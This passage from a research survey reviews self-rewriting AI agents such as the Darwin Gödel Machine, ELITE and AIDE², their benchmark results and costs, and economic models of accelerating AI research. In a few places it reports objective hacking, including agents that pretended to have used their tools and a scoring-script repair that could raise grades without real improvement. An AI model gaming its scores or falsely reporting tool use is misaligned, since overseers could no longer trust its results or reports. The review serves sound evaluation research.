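By this measure, the points that might be due to self-rewriting cost about twice as much as the others. That could still be reasonable, because later points are usually harder to get. But $22,000 could instead have paid for about 176 rounds of the frozen improver at its original rate, or for more attempts at each task.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a more expensive method that keeps improving is better than a cheaper one that stalls. They say the frozen improver's gains tapered off quickly, so another 96 rounds might not have helped it much. This is plausible, but they didn't run that comparison. They also didn't test the starting agent with several attempts per task, which would show how much of the gain came from more model calls.

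The DGM paper also argues that the method can be much cheaper on other problems, since testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks costs only about $5. It adds that language-model training was also very expensive at first, and that models keep getting better and cheaper. Finally, it suggests that the DGM's $22,000 may compare well with the salaries companies pay skilled engineers to develop leading coding agents. This last argument is about whether the DGM is useful, and it could well be right, but it applies equally to the frozen improver, which also worked without engineers and cost less than half as much.

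### The diagnosing model saw the private tests

The DGM's agents didn't see SWE-bench's private tests while solving tasks, but o1's prompt for diagnosing failures included those tests and their results, along with the agent's failed solution. In principle, o1 could have passed on hints that helped the next agent solve those particular tasks.

Zhang and colleagues prompted o1 to suggest improvements that would work on any project. They read the logs and code changes and found no sign that the agents had memorised solutions or written code for specific tests. None of the six edits in the winning line refers to a particular SWE-bench problem, which supports this finding. Zhang and colleagues have also released their code and the full model logs, so other researchers can check it.

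This design makes the 50.0% score a less reliable measure of ability on new tasks. It explains the 11-point gap less well, because the frozen-improver baseline differed only in which agent made the edits and should have had the same help from o1.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that objective hacking did occur in a separate experiment on agents that pretended to have used their tools.

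### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

If the DGM had found generally better ways to write code, its agents should also do better with other base models. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the model and leaving the scaffold alone:

| Benchmark | Base model | Starting agent | Best DGM agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
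| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent gained more than it had with the original model, but the Polyglot agent gained only 1.2 points, or about three of 225 tasks. Zhang and colleagues say that both agents' improvements carry over between models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot gains are too small to distinguish from noise.

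The starting scaffold probably explains much of the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scored slightly lower on SWE-bench with that scaffold. Brand and Denain give 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the full benchmark before any custom scaffolding, so the starting agent seems to have left most of the model's ability unused. An agent with better editing tools and several attempts per task could recover most of that ability, and the DGM's agent reached 59.5%.

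Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing a solution in a single file, so awkward file editing is less of a handicap. Both Claude models scored above 30% with the starting agent, which left less for a better scaffold to fix. The changes that helped o3-mini may have dealt with weaknesses the Claude models didn't have.

Moving the agents between benchmarks also gave uneven results. The agent that the DGM evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent, but on 200 tasks that gain is only about one standard error.

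Transfer between programming languages worked better. Zhang and colleagues ran one search using only Python tasks from Polyglot, then tested the resulting agent on the other languages. On those languages, it did much better than the starting agent and about as well as an agent from a search that had used all the languages.

The evidence fits the claim that the DGM found useful scaffold features, which helped most when the starting scaffold was holding the model back. Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim, taking the transfer results as evidence that the DGM learned general skills and didn't just exploit its benchmarks. Sakana AI goes further and calls the improvements "fundamental and broadly transferable". When Ren and colleagues later ran the DGM on a harder benchmark, its agents improved on that benchmark but barely changed on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot.

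In the tests of transfer between models, the agents solved tasks with a new base model but didn't use it for another round of self-editing. So these tests also don't show whether the agents became better at improving themselves.

### What the DGM could not change

The Darwin Gödel Machine's base models stayed fixed, which limits what its agents can do. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the agents would keep improving in a longer run.

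An agent also couldn't change the search procedure, including the rules for choosing parents and filling the archive, or the tasks used to score it. It couldn't change the diagnosis step either, so o1, a model outside the agent, decided what each new version should try to improve. The agent could mainly change the part of the improver that turned o1's requests into working code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this instruction-writing step a bottleneck. They customised it by hand for reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, ran the DGM on those tasks, and then used the resulting agents to improve agents that grade mathematics. The gain was about zero. An agent that gets better at coding may also get better at editing itself, but the DGM had no way to improve its self-editing when the task called for different skills.

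## Self-rewriting agents under tighter budgets and held-out tests, 2025–2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine favoured parents with high benchmark scores, and most of its $22,000 probably went on measuring those scores. Later systems were designed to choose parents better, or to choose them with fewer tests. Several research groups also checked the final agents on tasks not used in the search.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

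Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's benchmark score only weakly predicts its long-term potential for self-improvement. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the scores that guided the DGM and SICA had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with that potential. An agent can score well yet produce no better versions, and a mediocre one may have a feature that later versions build on.

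Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore judges an agent by its whole lineage, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

> promise of an agent = tasks its lineage has solved / tasks its lineage has attempted

Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks, and its two children solved 4 and 2 of 10. Agent B solved 4 of 10, but both of its children solved 7. A's lineage has solved 12 of 30 tasks (40%) and B's has solved 18 of 30 (60%). Choosing between the two, the DGM's formula would pick A 73% of the time. The HGM draws a random number for each agent and picks the agent with the higher number. Each draw is centred roughly on the lineage's success rate and varies less the more tasks the lineage has attempted. Early in a search, the HGM would choose B about 94% of the time. On the same two benchmarks, this lineage-based estimate had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with long-term potential.

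The HGM also spends its tests more carefully. The DGM gave every working agent at least 60 tasks. The HGM runs one task at a time, mostly on agents that have done well so far, and creates a new agent only when it has done enough testing:

> (number of tests so far)^α ≥ number of agents

With α = 0.6, the setting that Ren and colleagues later used, 100 tests allow about 16 agents and 800 tests allow about 55.

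The HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, while the better of the DGM and SICA solved 53.3%. The difference is two tasks, but the HGM used 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours. With GPT-5, a stronger base model, its agent also matched the best officially checked human-built agents on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark.

Wang and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of a lineage's promise would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. But the theorem assumes that proofs require no computation, and the amount they require was the main practical problem with Gödel machines.

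The HGM's lower cost has held up better than its higher score. When Ren and colleagues ran both systems on SWE-bench Pro, the HGM led by an average of less than two points, about the same as the standard deviation between runs. But it cost $30 instead of $45 and took 16 hours instead of 43, though it also ran more jobs in parallel.

### Getting more out of each test

When the DGM or HGM edits an agent, the model diagnosing the problem works from one failed attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model compare two attempts instead. Comparing one agent's attempts at different tasks can expose a recurring weakness, while comparing attempts at the same task by agents from different lineages can show what one of them did better. The attempts are already in the archive, so comparing them takes no extra testing.

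The comparison between the Mendel machine and the HGM is one of the fairer ones in the field, because each got 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. Both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 50.8%, the HGM's agent 77.9% and the Mendel machine's agent 93.2%. Each Polyglot search took 40 to 44 hours on eight high-end GPUs. On SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel machine's agent scored 78.3% and the HGM's 73.3%, a difference of three tasks.

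The Polyglot agents then attempted tasks from SWE-bench Pro without further changes. The starting agent scored 16.7%, the Mendel agent 26.7%, and the HGM's agent 13.3%. Removing either of the two kinds of comparison lowered the Polyglot score to 75–80%, about the HGM's level. Liu and colleagues say the expense limited how many independent searches they could run, so luck may explain part of the difference.

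Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, went after the cost of testing itself. In their system, SIFT, a language model reads the code of two agents and picks the one it expects to work better. A standard formula turns the results into a strength θ for each agent:

> probability that agent i beats agent j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

SIFT compares each new agent with up to ten others, at about 4 cents a comparison and 44 cents in total. Testing the agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6. SIFT still runs those tests, starting with the most promising agents, but it can build on an agent before its test results arrive.

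With o3-mini solving the tasks, SIFT's agent scored 35.1% on all 225 Polyglot tasks, against 30.7% for the DGM's. Three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The run used 20 to 30 edits instead of 80, and Fu and colleagues give its cost as $150 in one place and $87 in another. The judge was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than o3-mini. It seems to have mattered, because SIFT scored 29.8% without a judge and 31.6% with GPT-5 mini as the judge. Some of SIFT's improvement therefore depends on help from a better model, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

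The judge was most useful on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Two agents from the same search solved 19 and 18 of the 50 tasks used in it. On the full benchmark, the agent that had solved 19 averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%, while the agent that had solved 18, which the judge preferred, averaged 36.7%. The first agent's higher search score was probably luck. The judge had detected from the code that this agent's main new feature was switched off by default.

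Darzi and colleagues use a much simpler predictor to score edits before running them. At the start of each run, they test 96 edits and fit a linear formula to the results. The formula's inputs are the parent's score and eight numbers summarising the edit's text. They then score eight proposals at a time with the formula and test only the one with the highest predicted score.

They compared this with the HGM's way of choosing parents, using the same number of test runs and twelve searches per setting. These are the average scores on held-out tasks:

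| Base model and benchmark | Starting agent | HGM selection | Scoring edits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

Scoring edits first came out ahead every time, but by a small margin. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the 95% interval for its lead over HGM selection runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points. The predictor was weak, and testing the 96 edits needed to set it up took about two-thirds of the budget. Still, these experiments are unusually good evidence that both methods produce real but small gains, of 4 to 8 points, on held-out tasks.

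### Editing the improvement procedure

In all of these systems, the agent has little control over the procedure that decides what to improve. In the DGM, an outside model wrote every request for a change. Zhang and colleagues removed that restriction in DGM-Hyperagents, which combines the code that solves tasks and the code that modifies agents in one program. The modifying code can rewrite both. At the start, it receives the program's location, the earlier test results, the number of rounds left and an instruction that allows any change.

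The hyperagents added a memory that lasts between rounds and a way to track performance over time. On Polyglot they gained about as much as the DGM, although their improvement procedure wasn't designed specifically for coding. Hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were still good at producing better agents when moved to grading olympiad mathematics. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that modifies agents, not the part that solves tasks.

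This is more direct evidence than a rising coding score that the improver itself got better. But the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments, and Zhang and colleagues say the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further in one respect, because it evolves the agent that reviews the coding agents' work along with the coding agents.

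### ELITE: choosing changes without task scores

ELITE, which Ren and colleagues published in November 2026, never looks at how well a new agent solves tasks. (The name comes from "Explore-then-Integrate".) Each round works like this:

1. A language model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
2. The system makes each change in a separate copy of the current agent.
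3. Python scripts reject copies that don't compile, can't load their tools or change files they shouldn't.
4. The model reads about the remaining copies, inspects the best few closely and writes one new agent that combines their compatible changes.
5. If this agent passes stricter checks of its tool calls and main loop, it replaces the current agent. Otherwise the current agent stays.

In one round, the agent's shell tool timed out on very long output and didn't report a command's exit code, the number that shows whether the command failed. One copy of the agent fixed the exit code problem and another fixed the timeout. Ren and colleagues then ran a command that prints 100,000 lines and fails with code 7. The first copy timed out, the second returned every line but no code, and the agent that combined both fixes returned all the lines and the code.

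They ran ELITE, the DGM and the HGM three times each with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all from the same starting agent:

| | Starting agent | DGM | HGM | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Task evaluations during the search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
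| Hours | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Model fees | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The DGM and HGM used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, so only ELITE's score on that benchmark is held-out. That makes it impressive that ELITE came within three points of the others. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE was further behind on SWE-bench Pro (45.6%, against 50.0% and 48.3%) but again ahead on the other two benchmarks. The researchers didn't match the budgets, so these results don't show which system would do best for the same money.

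ELITE's success suggests that much of the gain in this kind of experiment comes from software knowledge already in the base model. After one run, Ren and colleagues tested all seven copies from the first successful round. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 60.0% for their parent. The seventh was broken and scored 3.3%. The combined agent scored 81.7%, so picking one of the six working copies at random would have done about as well.

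The starting agent had many obvious faults. It could edit a file only by replacing the whole thing, it could see only the first 10,000 characters of a file, and it ran every command in a new shell session. A model that has read a lot of code can recognise these problems without seeing any benchmark results. But the quality of the fix still matters. Li and colleagues point out that two of the DGM's agents aimed to add finer-grained editing, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

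Ren and colleagues also tried seven variations on ELITE. These three are the most informative:

| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| One change per round, with nothing to combine | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Keep the copy that scores highest on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| No checks for broken code | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

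Choosing by score, which took 210 task evaluations per round, gave the best result on SWE-bench Pro, but the Polyglot score ended slightly below the starting agent's 64.0%. This fits the idea that benchmark feedback partly teaches a system to do well on that benchmark. Making one change per round gave most of the gain on SWE-bench Pro and none on the other two, so comparing and combining several changes may have made ELITE's improvements more general. That is only a guess, because most variations had a single run on these small task sets.

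The last row is clearer, since it averages three runs, and there the whole gain disappeared without the checks. A self-editing agent apparently needs a reliable check that its new code works at all much more than it needs a precise measure of the code's quality.

Ren and colleagues also ran ELITE on mini-swe-agent, an established open-source scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5. A well-made agent like this should be harder to improve if ELITE mostly fixes obvious faults. The first accepted change raised the SWE-bench Pro score only from 71.7% to 73.3%, but after six the score had reached 83.3%. Scores on the other two benchmarks rose by 8 and 6 points. This was one run, and the 11.7-point gain amounts to seven tasks, but it suggests that ELITE can do more than repair a deliberately bare scaffold.

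None of the seven variations freezes the improver, so the experiments don't show whether ELITE's later agents were better at making changes than the first one.

### AIDE²: rewriting a research agent

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI tried to improve a research agent that runs experiments to make a program score higher. Coding benchmarks, by contrast, mostly test whether an agent can fix a bug or finish an exercise.

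AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets working code and a score to improve. It edits the code, runs it and tries again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code and tests whether the new version does better research.

The research agent sees only a public score while it works. AIDE² grades the solution it hands in on private data:

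> grade of an agent = average private score of its solutions across all tasks

The system keeps a rewrite only if its score on a hidden test beats the best so far. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had a better public score than the agent they were meant to replace, so the hidden test changed which rewrites were kept.

The tasks covered machine learning, algorithms for hard combinatorial problems, and improving other agents' scaffolds. Every version of the research agent used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and had the same budget for each task. The budget covered both model calls and running the code, so an agent couldn't raise its grade just by spending more, as some of the DGM's agents could. It could still use the money better, for example by writing shorter prompts so that it could run more experiments. Each round of the outer loop graded one new agent on the same tasks, which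 kept the evaluation budget constant over the run.

### Seven improvements in eight days

The main run tried 99 rewrites over eight days without human help. AIDE² accepted seven of them, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Weco repeated the process twice, and those runs accepted two and four rewrites. This suggests the system can find improvements repeatedly, though Weco's repeats aren't an independent replication.

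The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put the full history of its attempts into each prompt. The final agent splits its effort among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites. Every five steps, it continues the best solution under a different strategy, in case the current one is stuck. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which made prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run. If at least 15% of its solutions have bugs, it adds recent error messages to the prompt.

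Not everything it added was useful. One new rule was meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it, they found it had never changed a decision. Another change repaired a faulty scoring script on one task, which was reasonable but could raise the grade without making the agent a better researcher.

An agent that wins after 99 attempts on the same tasks may also have won only because it suits those tasks. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the starting agent, the best agents after steps 47 and 85, and the production agent on benchmarks that the search had never used. The last benchmark also tests a kind of problem that the search didn't include. Higher is better in every row, and the ± figures are standard errors.

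| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather model) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

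The final agent beat the starting agent on all four. This is some of the strongest evidence that a self-improvement loop can find changes that work elsewhere. The agent's rate of objective hacking on a separate set of tasks also fell, from 55% to 32%.

The final agent's results against the production agent are more mixed. It was clearly better on ALE-Bench, where two years of human work had produced an agent no better than the starting one. It tied on FML-Bench, and its lead on MLE-Bench is only about one standard error. The dramatic weather result comes from a single task with three runs per agent.

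The final scaffold also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final scaffold, while Claude Fable 5, a far stronger model, scored 1796 in the starting scaffold. On MLE-Bench, the final scaffold made no clear difference to Claude Fable 5's results.

### Whether AIDE² got faster at improving

AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Two of the seven came in the first six steps, and there is no sign that they came faster later. The held-out results also suggest a slowdown. Between steps 47 and 85, the agent improved clearly on ALE-Bench but hardly changed on the other three benchmarks. The average accepted rewrite raised the grade by about 0.011. Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the random variation between runs, so one or two of the seven rewrites may have raised the grade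 only by chance.

A more basic reason not to expect acceleration from this run is that Weco's production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did the rewriting throughout. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted version becomes the one edited in the next round. But no accepted version ever edited its successor, so the improver stayed the same and the gains were first-order.

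They tested the missing step separately, in what they call the ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent in that role. Each had three runs of 50 steps, starting with the step-47 agent as the one to improve. The average final grades were nearly equal, at 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the production agent.

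The step-47 agent seemed to make improvements faster than the production agent, though it didn't get any further. Its average grade reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because three runs of each agent are too few, and they say a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive. They conclude only that the step-47 agent was not obviously worse at the job.

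Scores on these tasks may also have had little room to rise. The main run ended at 0.778, almost the same as the averages in the ignition test, even though different agents were in charge. If Gemini 3 Flash can't score much above 0.78 on these tasks with this budget, a better improver couldn't have finished much higher. Harder tasks would make a better test, as would promoting each improved agent to the outer loop in turn. The ignition test made only one such promotion, too few to show a rising rate of gain even if the promoted agent had won.

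## Whether the gains compounded without more compute

AIDE²'s ignition test, which put an improved agent in charge of improving other agents, ended in a tie. Few other experiments have tested compounding even that directly. The table compares the main systems.

| System | Rounds | Total gain | Cost | Did the improver change? | Frozen-improver baseline at equal cost? | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
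| Eurisko (fleet design) | About 100 sessions | Two tournament wins | 1,300 CPU hours | Yes, its heuristics | No | Not measured |
| Learned optimisers training each other (2021) | Ten days of continuous training | From random weights to better than tuned Adam | Cluster with 500,000 cores | Yes | No | Sped up, then the run ended |
| STOP with GPT-4 | 4 | 59% to 82% on a held-out puzzle, compared with the seed improver | GPT-4 calls | Yes | No | Too short to judge |
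| AlphaEvolve | One loop through Gemini, taking months | 1% off Gemini's training time | A large company's resources | Only its prompts | No | A single step |
| SICA | 15 | 17% to 53% | $7,000 | Yes | No | Uneven, mostly by round 9 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | 20% to 50% | $22,000 | Partly | No, the baseline cost $10,000 | Uneven, with new highs after round 56 |
| R-Zero | 10 | 46% to 49%, then down to 35% | 10,000 candidate questions a round | Yes | No | Rise and collapse |
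| Autoresearch | Two to three days of experiments | About 10% faster training | One GPU | No | Not applicable | About 20 small gains |
| MetaRSI-v1 | 5 | 26.2 points | Matched budgets, with updates counted separately | Yes | Nearly | Shrinking gains |
| ELITE | 10 | 60% to 87% | About $8 | Yes | No | One big jump, then little |
| AIDE² | 99 | 0.703 to 0.778 | Eight days | Not in the main run | Only in the ignition test | No sign of speeding up |

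No run in the table combines a changing improver, a fair baseline and gains that grew from round to round. MetaRSI-v1 comes closest, but its gains shrank. The learned optimisers sped up, though from a random start.

This is weaker evidence against compounding than it looks, because most of these experiments couldn't have detected it. They were too short or had no baseline, and many used a score capped at 100%. People debating the question therefore also rely on economic models of AI research, which use data from whole companies and fields.

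### How the growth model works

The usual starting point is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, progress depends on how much research people do and on how good the technology already is:

> rate of improvement = θ × A^(1 − β) × R^λ

Here A is the level of software, such as how much work an AI system can do on a given computer, and R is research effort. The number β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant.

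Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

> growth rate ∝ A^(λ − β)

The returns parameter r is λ/β. On fixed hardware, software progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

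In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define r more intuitively as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers work on it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. With r = 1.3, each takes about 15% less time. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the two cases go like this:

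| Doubling | Days needed (r = 0.7) | Total days (r = 0.7) | Days needed (r = 1.3) | Total days (r = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 26 | 56 |
| 3 | 54 | 125 | 22 | 77 |
| 5 | 98 | 296 | 16 | 112 |
| 10 | 435 | 1,605 | 7 | 162 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. That takes over four years with r = 0.7 and less than six months with r = 1.3. With r = 1.3, any number of doublings takes less than 203 days in total, so in this model the software becomes infinitely good within that time. In reality, r would fall as the software approached physical limits.

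Progress can be very fast even when it is slowing down. With r = 0.7, software still becomes 32 times better in the first ten months. But the initial 30-day doubling time assumes AI that can already do all of AI research, and none of the systems in the first table can do that.

Requiring r to be above 1 is also a stricter test than requiring gains to compound. With r = 0.7, software goes from 1 to 2 in 30 days and from 2 to 4 in the next 40. The gains compound because software gains more per day in the second period, even though the growth rate falls.

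### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson report an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition from the research group Epoch AI, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. Eth and Davidson raise the likely value for AI to between 1 and 4, partly because efficiency measurements miss new abilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress happened while researchers were getting more hardware. Both adjustments are largely judgement calls, and 1 is in the middle of the final range.

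Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used data from OpenAI for one of their estimates. In Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, software efficiency grows about 3-fold a year, research compute 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. They guess that compute makes up two-thirds of research spending. Using logarithmic growth rates, that gives:

> r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

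This value of r is almost exactly 1, but it describes a company whose compute is growing. If compute stays fixed and only the number of AI researchers grows, r falls by a factor of three, to about 0.32, under a standard formula for combining the two inputs. The same correction puts all of the estimates below 1, including those based on counts of published papers.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead how much a better model speeds up research. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for acceleration multiplies three numbers:

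> return to research × extra research per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is about 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 measures how strongly the index responds to better algorithms, judging by its response to more training compute. Each extra index point would therefore have to raise research output by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

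Their estimate of the actual figure is about 9% per point, compounded. It is based on the 16-point gap between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and on an estimate by Anthropic's engineers that Claude made them about four times as productive. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But they also think the return per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 could understate the latest models' contribution. In a separate note for METR, two of them say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

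### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The most important disagreement is about how much progress depends on experiments. An AI company with a million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and fixed hardware would limit how many tests it could run. Extra AI researchers would remain useful if careful thought could replace most of those tests, but otherwise they would spend their time waiting for results.

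In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This elasticity measures how readily companies swap one for the other when prices change. Labour can largely replace compute if the elasticity is above 1, and can't replace it at all if the elasticity is 0.

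The first model gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and staff of 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee, which looks like easy substitution. The second model counted experiments close to the size of the leading models. These had become more expensive relative to staff, because the models grew faster than the price of compute fell. This model gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models.

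The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu assume that each company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs. That puts the ratio of research to training compute at 9, which is 27 times Whitfill and Wu's figure, unless the two sources define research compute differently. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu have no evidence that it did.

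Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the compute bottleneck. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Work on prompts and scaffolds needs little compute, which is why most of the low-compute systems in the first table focus on it.

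Some algorithms help only at large scale, so small experiments can miss them. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest, or about 3.4-fold and 16-fold over three years. A system limited to small hardware would miss much of this progress and couldn't check whether its discoveries work at larger scales.

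Training time could also slow self-improvement. If every new model takes two months to train, a loop that retrains the model can't finish a round in less than that, no matter how good the ideas are. Eth and Davidson think this would delay acceleration rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

### When the set of possible changes is fixed

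Even with unlimited experiments, a system can run out of useful changes to make. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) state this as a simple theorem in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. Suppose an agent keeps revising its work, and no version it can reach scores higher than B. Its total future gains then cannot exceed the difference between B and its current score, so the gain per round must shrink towards zero.

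An agent that scores 60% and has a ceiling of 90% can gain at most 30 more points, or six gains of five points each, however long it runs. It can keep improving at a steady rate only if the set of changes within its reach keeps growing. Even that might not be enough, since each addition could be worth less than the last.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that rewriting the scaffold can expand what an agent is able to check while the base model stays the same. An agent might write a script that runs one test in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check repairs it previously couldn't. They assume the frozen model still limits how far the agent can improve, but the agent could improve a lot, and quite unevenly, before reaching that limit.

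They tested how quickly the gains from revision level off by giving Claude models four rounds on each of 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The average gain in the share of tests passed fell from 15.6 points to 6.8 and then 2.9 for Claude Sonnet, and from 9.7 to 3.6 and then 3.3 for the weaker Claude Haiku. This fits the theorem, but the tasks that remained unsolved were also the harder ones, so the gains might have shrunk even without a ceiling.

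They also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of changed code fell as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools showed the same pattern. Because people also make big changes first and then polish, the levelling doesn't show that the agents had run out of reachable changes.

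Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment, which they haven't run, to test whether better scaffolds extend what a model can do. It would keep the model fixed and improve the scaffold in steps: no tools, then the ability to run tests, then search, then the ability to write tools and keep them. If a scaffold does extend what the model can do, the agent should solve tasks that it couldn't solve before in any number of attempts.

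The theorem also applies to every percentage score in the first table. To look for lasting acceleration, researchers would need an open-ended measure, such as program speed, though that also has physical limits.

### Better scaffolds and better models

Self-improvement experiments have mostly changed scaffolds, while commercial progress has also come from new base models. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer test, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not raise the score with the starting scaffold but raised it by 9.5 points with the evolved one. This interaction makes it hard to separate the effects of the scaffold and the model.

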